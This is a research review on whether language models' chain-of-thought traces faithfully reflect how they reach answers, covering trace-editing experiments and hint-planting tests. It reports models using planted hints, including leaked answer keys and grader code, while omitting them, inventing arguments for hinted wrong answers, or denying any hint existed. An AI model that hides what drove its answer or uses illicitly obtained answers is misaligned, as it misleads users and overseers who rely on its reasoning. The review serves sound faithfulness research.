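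The wording of the reasoning may help more in judging whether an answer is right. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that hedges and words such as "alternatively" were much more common in incorrect responses. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) linked "might" and "I think" to wrong answers, and "because" and "therefore" to right ones. But a small model that has learned the form of an argument can write "therefore" even when the conclusion doesn't follow, so counting these words would be a weak test of any single trace.

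Rathi and colleagues also showed bilingual participants hard geography questions with the opening words of a model's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the model or look up the answer. People relied on about 65 percent of the strongly worded replies. Multiplying the English reliance rate by the English error rate for Llama-3.1-8B gives a 25 percent chance that someone relies on a wrong answer when the reply is strongly worded.

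That calculation is only a rough estimate, because it combines trivia questions with exam questions and assumes that people trust right and wrong answers equally. The problem may be worse in ordinary use. Rathi and colleagues note that people rely even more on plain statements with no marker of certainty, which is how models usually write unless told otherwise.

### Why some reasoning models are better calibrated

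Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models with instruction-tuned models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters, on six sets of questions. Each model reasoned and then chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, have identical figures in every column, probably because of a copying error. If one of them is left out, the count is 27 of 30.

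Yoon and colleagues attribute these models' calibration to the way they reason. When R1-Distill-Qwen-32B worked out which Athenian set up the council of 500, its answer was Cleisthenes throughout, but its confidence fell when it considered Pericles and recovered when it rejected him. To test whether such steps matter, the researchers had GPT-4.1 edit the model's reasoning traces, then asked the model for its answer and confidence again. On trivia questions, the original traces gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04. Removing expressions of doubt raised it to 0.11, and removing alternatives and backtracking raised it to 0.16, about the same as with no trace.

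Accuracy hardly changed, so the one-sided traces mostly affected confidence. This is close to the experiment that Fu and colleagues didn't run, and it supports their explanation. Text that argues for only one answer makes a model overconfident in it, but discussing other answers can limit that confidence.

The two studies also differ in that Fu and colleagues compared answers given with and without a trace, whereas Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models' traces with ordinary models' traces. When Yoon and colleagues cut the traces short at different points, the reasoning models became better calibrated as the trace went on, but the ordinary models didn't. On one set of questions, the ordinary models had their best Brier scores before they had written anything, which agrees with Fu and colleagues' findings.

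The effect of reasoning also depends on how confidence is measured. Yoon and colleagues measured the confidence a model states, which can reflect its uncertainty. The probability it gives its answer letter still reflects the conclusion it has just written. Welch and colleagues found that answer probabilities became less informative when they prompted the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B to reason, and even less informative in the reasoning version, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. A reasoning model could therefore state a sensible 70 percent confidence and still give its chosen letter a probability of 99 percent.

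Longer reasoning doesn't reliably improve calibration, even for stated confidence. Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" to the end of models' traces to make them continue, but this didn't consistently improve calibration. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) found that larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident when they judged how certain experts were about climate and health claims. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), deeper reasoning also raised the ECE on questions that models got wrong at every depth, by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

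The results of Fu and colleagues probably apply better to small models, at least those not trained to reason. Yoon and colleagues found that the advantage of reasoning models shrank as the models got smaller. They also improved the calibration of ordinary 32-billion-parameter models by putting three examples of slow, self-questioning reasoning in the prompt, which cut one model's ECE on trivia from 0.15 to 0.03. A small model might copy the "wait" and "maybe" from such examples without checking its reasoning, as Advani found when telling small models to verify their steps.

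## Testing a trace by removing, cutting or corrupting it

Yoon and colleagues edited traces mainly to see how a model's confidence changed. Researchers can use the same method to test whether a trace produces the answer. If a model gives the same answer however they edit its trace, the trace probably didn't produce that answer.

### Four ways to edit a trace

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried four edits on the reasoning traces of a model with 175 billion parameters. In one of their questions, 30 percent of an imaginary people own at least one TV, and 24 percent of those owners own at least four. The model has to choose the percentage of the whole population that owns at least four, and the options are 0.084, 24, 4.67, 7.2 and 15.6 percent. In its trace, the model multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly picks 7.2 percent.

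- *Cutting the trace early.* The researchers kept none of the trace, then the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and asked for a forced answer each time. If the model already answers 7.2 percent without any trace, its reasoning looks post-hoc.
- *Inserting a mistake.* Another model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, such as 20 percent instead of 24. The original model then continued from the error. It worked out 6 percent, which isn't an option, and picked 4.67 percent, although 7.2 is slightly closer. A model that had settled on its answer beforehand should have ignored the mistake.
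- *Paraphrasing.* A model that couldn't see the question reworded the start of the trace, and the original model continued from there. If accuracy fell, the exact wording might have carried information that a human reader can't see, like a code.
- *Filler.* The researchers replaced the trace with a row of ellipses. Extra tokens give a model more computation before it answers, so it might do useful work that the trace doesn't mention. In that case, dots should help as much as words.

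Each edit checks for one way of being unfaithful, so a trace that passes all four could still be unfaithful in some other way.

### The area over the curve

Lanham and colleagues scored the first two edits by how often the answer matched the one the model gave after its full, original trace. For the cutting test, you can plot this match against the fraction of the trace that the model has seen. The *area over the curve*, or AOC, is the space between the plotted line and a perfect match:

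$$\text{AOC} = \sum_{L} w_L \left(1 - \int_0^1 m_L(t)\, dt\right)$$

Here m is the share of matching answers after a fraction t of an L-sentence trace, and w is the share of traces with L sentences.

Suppose every trace has three sentences. The model's answer matches its full-trace answer 60 percent of the time with no trace, 70 percent after one sentence, 90 percent after two and 100 percent after all three. If straight lines join these points, the area under the curve is 0.8 and the area over the curve (AOC) is 0.2. An AOC of zero would mean that cutting the trace never changed the answer.

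The table gives the results for eight multiple-choice tests, with accuracy in percent.

| Test | AOC, cutting | AOC, mistakes | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
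| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

The trace changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on AQuA but less than 10 percent of the time on the three science tests, because the model could already answer most of the science questions without it.

You can't judge a trace's influence from the accuracy it adds, because it can change many answers with little net gain. On LogiQA, the trace raised accuracy by only 1 point, but the AOC was the second highest, so the trace must have spoiled nearly as many answers as it corrected.

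Inserting mistakes gave a higher AOC than cutting the trace on every test. Some of that difference may be chance, because the model generated the rest of the trace again and might have reached a different answer even if no mistake had been inserted.

Filler didn't improve accuracy on any test, and paraphrasing barely changed it. So neither extra computation nor information hidden in the wording explains why traces helped this model. These results are from 2023 and a model much larger than the small models this report covers, though Lanham and colleagues also found that their smaller models often depended more on their traces.

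### Separating the trace from the question

In all of these tests the model can still see the question, so it can answer from the question, the trace or both. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) used *causal mediation analysis* to split the question's effect on the answer into the part that passes through the trace (the indirect effect) and the part that bypasses it (the direct effect).

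One of their questions asks whether the sea god Poseidon is similar to Vulcan, the god of fire. The trace for it points to no. They changed Vulcan to Neptune, another sea god, and got a second trace that points to yes. Then they mixed the questions and traces:

$$\text{indirect effect} = \text{Acc}(Y_{00}) - \text{Acc}(Y_{01})$$

$$\text{direct effect} = \text{Acc}(Y_{00}) - \text{Acc}(Y_{10})$$

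The first subscript is the question, the second is the trace, and 0 marks the originals. For Y₀₁, the model gets the Vulcan question with the Neptune trace, and it will answer yes if it follows the trace. For Y₁₀, it gets the Neptune question with the Vulcan trace, and it will answer yes if it follows the question. In both cases the original answer is no, so a yes lowers the accuracy that the formula subtracts.

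Suppose a model answers correctly 80 percent of the time with the original question and trace, 50 percent when only the trace is replaced, and 70 percent when only the question is replaced. The indirect effect is 30 points and the direct effect is 10, so the trace affects this model's accuracy more than the question does.

The table shows the results, in points, for the models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions like the one about Poseidon, and GSM8K has maths problems.

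| Model | StrategyQA, indirect | StrategyQA, direct | GSM8K, indirect | GSM8K, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24.5 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, with solved examples | 24.9 | 10.0 | 45.6 | 0.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 8.4 | 30.5 | 1.4 | 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 21.2 | 17.9 | 25.1 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | 31.6 | 31.9 | 35.5 | 4.7 |
| Flan-T5-11B | 36.9 | 35.7 | 31.2 | 12.2 |
| Flan-Alpaca-11B | 31.2 | 47.9 | 25.0 | 7.9 |
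| Stable Vicuna-13B | 3.5 | 2.5 | 45.1 | 2.4 |

On maths, the trace affected the answer much more than the question did in every model except Llama-2-7B-Chat. On the yes-or-no questions, the trace and the question often had about equal effects. Paul and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback, which Llama-2-7B-Chat had received, makes models less likely to follow their traces. But they also class Stable Vicuna as trained on human feedback, and its indirect effect on maths was the second highest in the table.

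They conclude that untuned models of this size are systematically unfaithful, which seems too strong. An indirect effect of 27.5 points is large for a model that started at 30 percent accuracy but modest for one that started at 90. On a third task, about causal reasoning, the effects were close to zero for most of the small models, probably because these models were nearly guessing and had little accuracy to lose.

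GPT-4 also wrote all the traces for these models, so the figures show whether a small model follows reasoning it is given. They provide little evidence of how it uses its own reasoning.

### Deleting one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, worked with each model's own trace. They deleted one sentence at a time and checked whether the answer changed. Then they showed the model each sentence alone, along with the question, and checked whether it gave the same answer. *Necessity* is the share of sentences whose deletion changes the answer. *Sufficiency* is the share that recover the answer alone. The combined score is

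$$\text{score} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

If deleting two of six sentences changes the answer, and one of the six is enough alone, the score is 0.33 × 0.83, or about 0.28.

Their main results are for 16 large models, but they also give an average for six small ones with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. On maths problems, the small models had a necessity of 55 percent and a sufficiency of 14 percent, for a score of 0.47. On judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, they had a necessity of 8 percent and a sufficiency of 76 percent, for a score of 0.02. A single word can be enough to tell whether a review is positive, while a calculation usually needs every step.

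Basu and Chakraborty's multiple-choice results come from larger models, and the score is hard to interpret. On medical exam questions, deletions changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer 1.7 percent of the time and Nemotron-Ultra's 73 percent. Basu and Chakraborty take high necessity as a sign of genuine reasoning. But Nemotron-Ultra got only 26 percent of the questions right, and a model close to guessing might change its answer after almost any edit. Rewording an irrelevant sentence would have shown how much of the 73 percent was instability.

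Sufficiency has a similar problem because the model still sees the question. On ARC, single sentences recovered Claude Opus's answer 94 percent of the time, and its accuracy was also 94 percent. The model may have ignored the sentence and answered the question again.

A trace can also have a low necessity score when its reasoning is good. Suppose a trace supports the answer that the whale is the mammal with two facts: whales breathe air, and they suckle their young. You could delete either fact and the other would still support the answer. Basu and Chakraborty reply that if a model has k separate routes to an answer, each sufficient alone, necessity can be at most 1/k. From GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1 percent on film reviews, they infer at least 1,000 routes, which would be absurd. But under their formula, 1,000 is the *maximum* number of routes. Two would be enough to bring necessity down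 to zero, so their reply does not answer the objection.

Deleting one sentence at a time can also miss a model's dependence on the trace as a whole. Kimi-K2.5, a very large model, solved 96 percent of maths problems with a trace and 2 percent without one, yet deleting a sentence changed its answer only 1.4 percent of the time. The remaining sentences may have made up for the missing one, or one of them may have contained the answer.

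### Small models often build on an inserted error

Inserting an error avoids the problem of redundant steps, because the altered text now leads to a different answer. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first steps of a correct solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it. In a second version, one equation had a wrong result. The table shows accuracy in percent on 100 problems for nine of the models.

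| Model | Correct start | Start with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 61 |
| Ministral 8B | 98 | 69 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 73 |
| Mistral Large | 97 | 89 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 92 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 |

The two smallest models lost 58 and 56 points, and the two 8-billion-parameter models lost 35 and 29. In one problem, a boy has 42 + 14 buttons and gives away half. The supplied solution gave the sum as 54 instead of 56, and GPT-4o-mini halved 54 without flagging the error and answered 27. In another problem, Gemini 3 Flash labeled the false figure a typo and calculated the correct one.

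Aravindan and Kejriwal studied robustness, so they count following the error as a failure. In a test of faithfulness, the same behaviour counts in the model's favour, because it shows that the written steps affect the answer. Ministral 3B therefore ranks worst for robustness but best for faithfulness on this test.

### Needing a trace and being swayed by one

Cutting a trace or replacing it with dots shows whether the model needs it to reach its answer, while inserting an error or swapping in another trace shows whether text in that position can influence the answer. A model that gives the same answer without its trace might still change that answer when the trace contains an error.

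*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), another version of Cox and colleagues' study, draws this distinction explicitly. On the anachronism questions, the small models usually reached the same answer without their own trace, yet a false trace changed more than half of their answers. So the fact that a false trace changes a model's answer can't show that the model's own trace produced the original one.

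Need depends partly on the task. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) defines it as the accuracy a model loses when something unrelated replaces its finished trace:

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy with its own trace} - \text{accuracy with the replacement}$$

Some tasks can only be done in sequence, like a long calculation in which each step uses the previous result. The paper proves that on the most strictly sequential tasks, a model's accuracy depends entirely on what its trace contains, however the model is trained. Recalling the symptoms of anaphylaxis isn't such a task, so a model could well do it without a trace.

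A trace's influence also seems to grow with difficulty. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested three small models on questions each had answered correctly. They changed one step of the model's own trace, removed everything after it and made the model continue. On multiple-choice questions, the changed step might state that a wrong option was correct, rule out the right one or contradict a fact. The table shows how often each model followed the error to a wrong answer, with its normal accuracy in brackets. BBH is a set of hard reasoning tasks.

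| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on tests where they were less accurate. The pattern also held within MMLU, where the format is always the same. For example, Gemma followed 7.5 percent of errors in high-school psychology and 53.7 percent in global facts. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model of the three, followed far fewer errors and didn't show the same steady trend.

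The comparison within MMLU is the safest. Two people checked a random sample by hand and found that the models had followed the error in 24 percent of the BBH cases, compared with 44 percent according to the automatic labels. The order of the three tests stayed the same.

These results appear to clash with Aravindan and Kejriwal's. Llama-3.1-8B lost 35 points to arithmetic errors on GSM8K in their test, but followed only 12.4 percent of errors on the same set here. One likely reason is that Aravindan and Kejriwal always falsified the result of an equation, while Jia and Mu changed a number or swapped an operator, which may leave the right result in the text. If "3 + 4 = 7" becomes "3 − 4 = 7", the model can still use the 7. Their models were also continuing their own reasoning rather than a solution someone else had started. The rate at which a model follows errors is therefore hard to interpret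 without the details of the edit.

### Copying the stated answer

Worked solutions usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24", so a model could follow a corrupted trace by copying the number without following the reasoning. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested this by corrupting the last third of solutions to GSM8K problems. Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy fell by 76 points. When Garcia first removed the final answer statement and left the rest of the reasoning in place, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

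Garcia also kept all the correct steps and changed only the stated answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave the wrong answer in 63 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model. Phi-4, with 14 billion, did so 30 percent of the time, and Qwen 2.5-32B about 1 percent of the time.

This is a serious problem for the small-model results because Jia and Mu's edits to multiple-choice traces put forward a wrong option. A model that follows them may be copying a letter rather than reasoning from a false premise. The necessity test has the reverse problem, because if the model copies its answer from a closing sentence, deleting any other sentence will change nothing.

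Small models can use the steps of a solution when it doesn't contain an answer to copy. On 60 synthetic problems with such solutions, corrupting the first third of the solution cut accuracy by 77 points. Garcia recommends three checks for any such study: asking the question with no trace, noting where the answer appears in the trace, and corrupting each part of the trace in turn. These experiments supplied the solutions to the models, so the results show how a model reads a finished argument. When the models wrote their own solutions, fewer than 5 percent of answers were settled early.

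### Reasoning models usually recover

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited the traces of nine reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used only problems that all nine had solved, made one of seven edits at one of five points in the trace, and had the model continue eight times. The edits included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the opening of a trace on another subject.

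Most models still reached the right answer in most of their attempts. After the invented fact, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the problem. Early edits did more harm than late ones, and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the smallest model, recovered least often. It may have solved some of the problems by luck the first time, in which case it would have failed some of them on a second attempt even without an edit.

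Recovering from an inserted Wikipedia paragraph made the smallest model's traces more than seven times as long and the 7-billion-parameter version's a little over twice as long.

Paraphrasing did the most consistent damage, although it was meant to be harmless. It cut the share of sentences expressing doubt from about 15 percent to 7 percent, and the models continued in the more assured style. Their traces became shorter and their answers less accurate. Lanham and colleagues had found that paraphrasing had little effect, but their model wasn't trained to check itself as it went. In a reasoning model, phrases like "wait" and "let me check" seem to contribute to the reasoning.

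*RFEval* (2026) inserts flawed reasoning into reasoning models' traces and classifies the ways they fail to recover. In the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, most failures were inconsistencies, where the model didn't keep to one position after the flawed step. In MiMo-7B-RL, 69 percent of failures involved a lack of causal influence, which suggests that the reasoning may have changed without a matching change in the answer.

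### Text the model would not have written

Most of these edits produce text that the model would never have written, such as forty ellipses in place of its reasoning. Lanham and colleagues suspect that the strangeness of long filler slightly lowered accuracy on two of their tests. Models may also detect that another model wrote part of a trace. In von Recum and colleagues' experiment, a model sometimes wrote "Wait" after a correct step from another model, then accepted the step. In their mathematical argument for their score, Basu and Chakraborty assume that a model processes a trace with a missing sentence as it would a genuine one. If the model detects the gap and fills it in, the score will be too low.

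Which model wrote a trace may matter less than this suggests. Von Recum and colleagues had models continue each other's edited traces, and found that recovery depended on which model continued the trace. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B recovered on 65 percent of problems when continuing its own traces and 67 percent when continuing those of QwQ-32B, a much stronger model. QwQ-32B recovered on 97 percent when continuing the small model's traces.

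Jia and Mu defend unnatural edits because models increasingly read steps they didn't write, such as search results or another model's output, and it is useful to know whether a false step will mislead them. That is a good reason to measure the influence of edited steps, but the results don't show what the model's own, unedited trace did. Cutting the trace short is the edit least open to this objection, since the model wrote every word that remains and only the interruption is artificial.

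Another approach is to correct the model's own mistakes. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate steps into the answer, such as adding up the marks for each part of a student's work. If the model has given a part the wrong mark, the researchers correct it and ask for the total again. The rule determines what the new total should be. Ordinary exam questions have no such rule, so it is often unclear how much changing a sentence in the trace should affect the answer.

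### When ignoring a mistake is the right thing to do

If a model reads "42 + 14 = 54" in its trace and rightly continues with 56, most of these tests would count the trace as unfaithful. Paul and colleagues saw this with GPT-4 on maths problems. It treated the edited steps as wrong and wrote correct ones, so its indirect effect was only 21 points, compared with 56 for the weaker ChatGPT.

In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways a model can recover from an error in its reasoning text. They call a recovery faithful if the model points out the error and corrects it, because the text still explains the answer. They call it unfaithful if the model reaches the right answer without mentioning the error, because the text no longer supports that answer. They labelled the responses by hand because they couldn't get a language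 model to do it accurately.

In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B maths problems and raised a number in the trace by either 1 or 101. All three models recovered, meaning they reached the correct answer despite the error, more often when the error was large and so easier to spot. GPT-4 pointed out large errors more often than small ones and silently corrected them less often. In the other two models, most of the additional recoveries from large errors were silent. All three pointed out more errors when asked to notice and fix mistakes.

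For small models, the best evidence on silent and explicit recoveries comes from Jia and Mu, though the share of each is hard to measure. They used a language model to classify the recoveries. Depending on how they worded its instructions, silent recoveries made up anywhere from 4 to 89 percent of the cases where the model hadn't followed the error. Two human readers agreed with each other on 97 percent of cases, so people can tell the difference, and these readers classed many of the supposed corrections as silent. On GSM8K, where the answers hardly ever followed the error, Gemma-2-9B openly corrected it less than 2 percent of the time.

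A silent recovery doesn't prove that the original trace was unfaithful. Suppose a model writes "seven sevens are 49, and another 7 makes 56", and a researcher changes 49 to 48. The model still answers 56. It may never have used the sum, or it may have done the sum internally and used its own result instead of the altered text. In the second case, the original trace described the calculation correctly even though the model didn't need to read it. Jia and Mu accept that their test can't rule this out, because it measures whether the written steps constrain the answer, not whether they match the model's internal computation.

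## Testing a trace by changing the question

Instead of editing a trace, researchers can leave it alone, alter the question and check whether the trace mentions the change.

### Planting a hint

Take the anaphylaxis question again. A researcher asks it plain, and the model answers b. The researcher then asks it again with an added line stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is d. If the model still answers b, the hint had no visible effect and the case drops out. If it switches to d, the hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful trace should mention the professor. The *disclosure rate* is the share of switched answers whose traces do this:

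$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted option whose trace credits the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted option}}$$

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Their best-known hint is a pattern in the prompt's solved examples, whose options they reordered so that the right answer was always A. On a new question, the models then tended to choose A more often, and their traces contained arguments for A on its merits but no mention of the pattern. Models often favour some letters already, so the comparison needs a second prompt whose examples have their answers spread over the letters.

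*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) later varied the cue by putting a black square beside the right answer in each example and beside a wrong answer in the final question. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts cases where a reasoning model not only omitted the hint that had affected its answer but also wrote that it saw no hints in the question.

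### Six kinds of hint

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two large reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six types of hint: a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the option before, a visual pattern, hidden data attached to the question, grading code that revealed the answer, and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

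In a study by Anthropic, which makes Claude, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the figures were 41 and 19 percent. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Traces for harder questions were also less likely to mention the hint.

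The researchers then trained an earlier version of Claude on difficult mathematics and coding problems, rewarding only correct answers. They hoped a model that relied more on its trace would also disclose more in it. Disclosure rose at first, but levelled off at 28 percent on MMLU and 20 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In another experiment, they rewarded models for choosing the wrong option that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose that option more than 99 percent of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2 percent of the time. Some traces contained a made-up case for the wrong option, and others switched to it abruptly at the end.

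Anthropic notes that these questions may have been too easy to need a trace. If a model has to write out its reasoning to do a task, it might be unable to use a hint without mentioning it.

### Answers that would have changed anyway

Some answers would have switched to the hinted option even without the hint, because models can answer the same question differently on different runs. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence about faithfulness. If chance caused the switch, a trace that doesn't mention the hint hasn't left out anything that caused it.

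Chen and colleagues correct for this by looking at switches to options that nobody hinted at:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{q}{(n-2)\,p} \qquad\qquad \text{corrected rate} = \min\left(\frac{\text{disclosure rate}}{\alpha},\ 1\right)$$

Among questions where the model didn't choose the hinted option without the hint, p is the share of answers that switch to that option when the hint is added, q is the share that switch to any other option, and n is the number of options. With four options, a model that first answers b and gets a hint towards d can still drift to a or c, so there are n − 2 other options it could switch to. If drift is equally likely to land on each option, q/(n − 2) estimates the share of answers that drifted to d by chance. α is the share of switches to the hinted option that the hint caused.

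Suppose 20 percent of answers switch to the hinted option and 8 percent switch to either of the other two options. Chance accounts for about 4 of the 20 points, so α is 0.8. Dividing a disclosure rate of 40 percent by α raises it to 50 percent.

The correction assumes that drift is equally likely to move an answer to any of the other options, which is often false for small models. It also assumes that a trace never attributes the answer to the hint when the switch was due to chance. You could avoid the first assumption by asking the plain question twice, without the hint, and counting how often the answer moves to the option the hint would have suggested. The correction probably matters more for small models, since Ok and colleagues found that less accurate models change their answers more readily.

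### Twelve open models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) is the largest hint study to include small models. It covers 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, and 498 four-option questions, 300 from MMLU and 198 from GPQA. Young asked each model every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs. All six hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option, chosen at random.

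Five of the hints added text:

- *Professor*: a Stanford expert in the subject believes the answer is this option.
- *Consistency*: the model chose this option in an earlier conversation.
- *Metadata*: a tag attached to the question lists this option as the answer.
- *Grader*: the automatic grading system expects this letter.
- *Unethical*: someone got this answer from the answer key without authorisation, and the model should use it.

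The sixth hint moved the wrong option to position A and added no text, so Young left it out of the disclosure results. The other five produced 10,276 switches to the hinted option. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge from each trace whether the answer depended on the hint. By this measure, the traces disclosed the hint in 69.7 percent of cases overall, ranging from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

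Two of the 12 models, OLMo-3-7B-Think and Nemotron-Nano-9B, are small. The table compares their disclosure rates, in percent, with those of the best model and of all 12 together.

| Hint | OLMo-3-7B | Nemotron-9B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | All 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 25.0 | 58.1 | 37.0 | 35.5 |
| Professor | 57.5 | 54.4 | 67.1 | 53.9 |
| Metadata | 59.3 | 74.8 | 76.8 | 69.9 |
| Grader | 62.5 | 59.0 | 94.0 | 77.7 |
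| Unethical | 63.7 | 58.6 | 98.1 | 79.4 |
| All five | 56.9 | 60.9 | 89.9 | 69.7 |

Hints changed about a quarter of the small models' answers, a smaller share than for most of the larger models. The small models disclosed hints less often than average overall, mainly because of the grader and unethical hints, which the best large models nearly always mentioned. Both small models disclosed the professor hint at slightly above the pooled rate, and Nemotron-9B disclosed the consistency hint more often than any other model. OLMo-3-7B wrote the longest traces of all 12 models, with a median of 3,818 tokens, but ranked tenth for disclosure, so a longer trace isn't necessarily more complete.

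Young suggests that training encourages models to flag rule-breaking, so they acknowledge it more readily than social pressure, such as an expert's opinion. That could be right, but the hints also differ in how direct they are. The unethical hint included an instruction to use the information. The consistency hint included a request to reason independently, along with a suggestion to consider the earlier answer. Models may report a direct instruction more readily than a mild suggestion.

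Chance switches may also partly explain the consistency hint's low disclosure rate. Young does not correct for them, but the hint that only reordered the options gives a rough estimate of how often they happen. It moved 186 of 5,976 answers to the target, or about 3 percent. The consistency hint moved about 11 percent, so more than a quarter of those switches might have happened anyway. Correcting for that would raise its disclosure rate from 35.5 to about 50 percent. For the unethical hint, which moved 54 percent of answers, the correction would be only a few points.

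DeepSeek-R1 disclosed hints in 74.8 percent of cases in Young's study, compared with 39 percent in Chen and colleagues' study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a different standard for what counts as disclosure. Because a disclosure rate depends on the model, the hints and the judge, comparing rates from different studies can easily mislead.

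Which text the judge reads also matters, because many products show users only a model's final response. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), found that for 55.4 percent of hint-driven answers, the hint appeared in the trace but not in the response, and for 11.8 percent it appeared in neither.

### Mentioning a hint and depending on it

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, judged the same 10,276 traces in three ways. The first method searched for phrases such as "professor suggested". The second ran the same search, then had three language models vote on any trace without a match. The third used the Claude Sonnet 4 judge. The table gives each method's disclosure rate, in percent, for the two small models, two larger ones and the full set.

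| Model | Phrase search | Search, then vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 70.9 | 80.2 | 56.9 |
| Nemotron-9B | 37.5 | 67.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| All 12 models | 74.4 | 82.6 | 69.7 |

The overall rates differ by up to 12.9 points, and the order of the models changes too. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by the second method and seventh by the third. OLMo-3-7B is 33 points ahead of Nemotron-9B on the phrase search and 4 points behind it according to Claude, so we can't tell from this study which of the two small models discloses more.

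Most of the disagreement involves traces in which the model mentions a hint and then argues for the answer on other grounds. Typically, the model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and writes that it also arrives at B. The phrase search counts this as disclosure. Claude usually doesn't, because the trace presents the hint as incidental. For the professor hint, 883 traces passed the second method and failed the third, while only 2 did the reverse.

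Young considers both readings defensible, but the stricter one seems closer to the purpose of the test. The model had chosen a different option when the question didn't mention a professor, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false, unless the switch was due to chance. But if you only want a warning that a hint was present, a bare mention is enough. No person labelled these traces, so it's unclear how often Claude applied its own standard correctly.

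### Cues that arrive through tools

All of these hints were in the prompt, but a model that works as an agent also reads emails, notes and search results that its tools return. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues ...*, tested whether models' disclosure of a cue depends on its source. They tested 15 open models, including small ones such as Qwen 3.5 4B and 9B and OLMo 3 7B.

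Their questions ask for an opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and have no answer key. The cue reveals what the user would like to hear, for instance by indicating that the user is conservative. The same wording appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The cue may be explicit, such as a summary of the user's politics, or implicit, such as a browsing history from which the model has to infer them.

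Gema and colleagues require the trace to record a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference, which is stricter than requiring a mention. Among answers that matched the preference, all 15 models recorded this decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came from the user, by 8 to 77 percentage points. All 15 also recorded it less often for implicit cues than for explicit ones.

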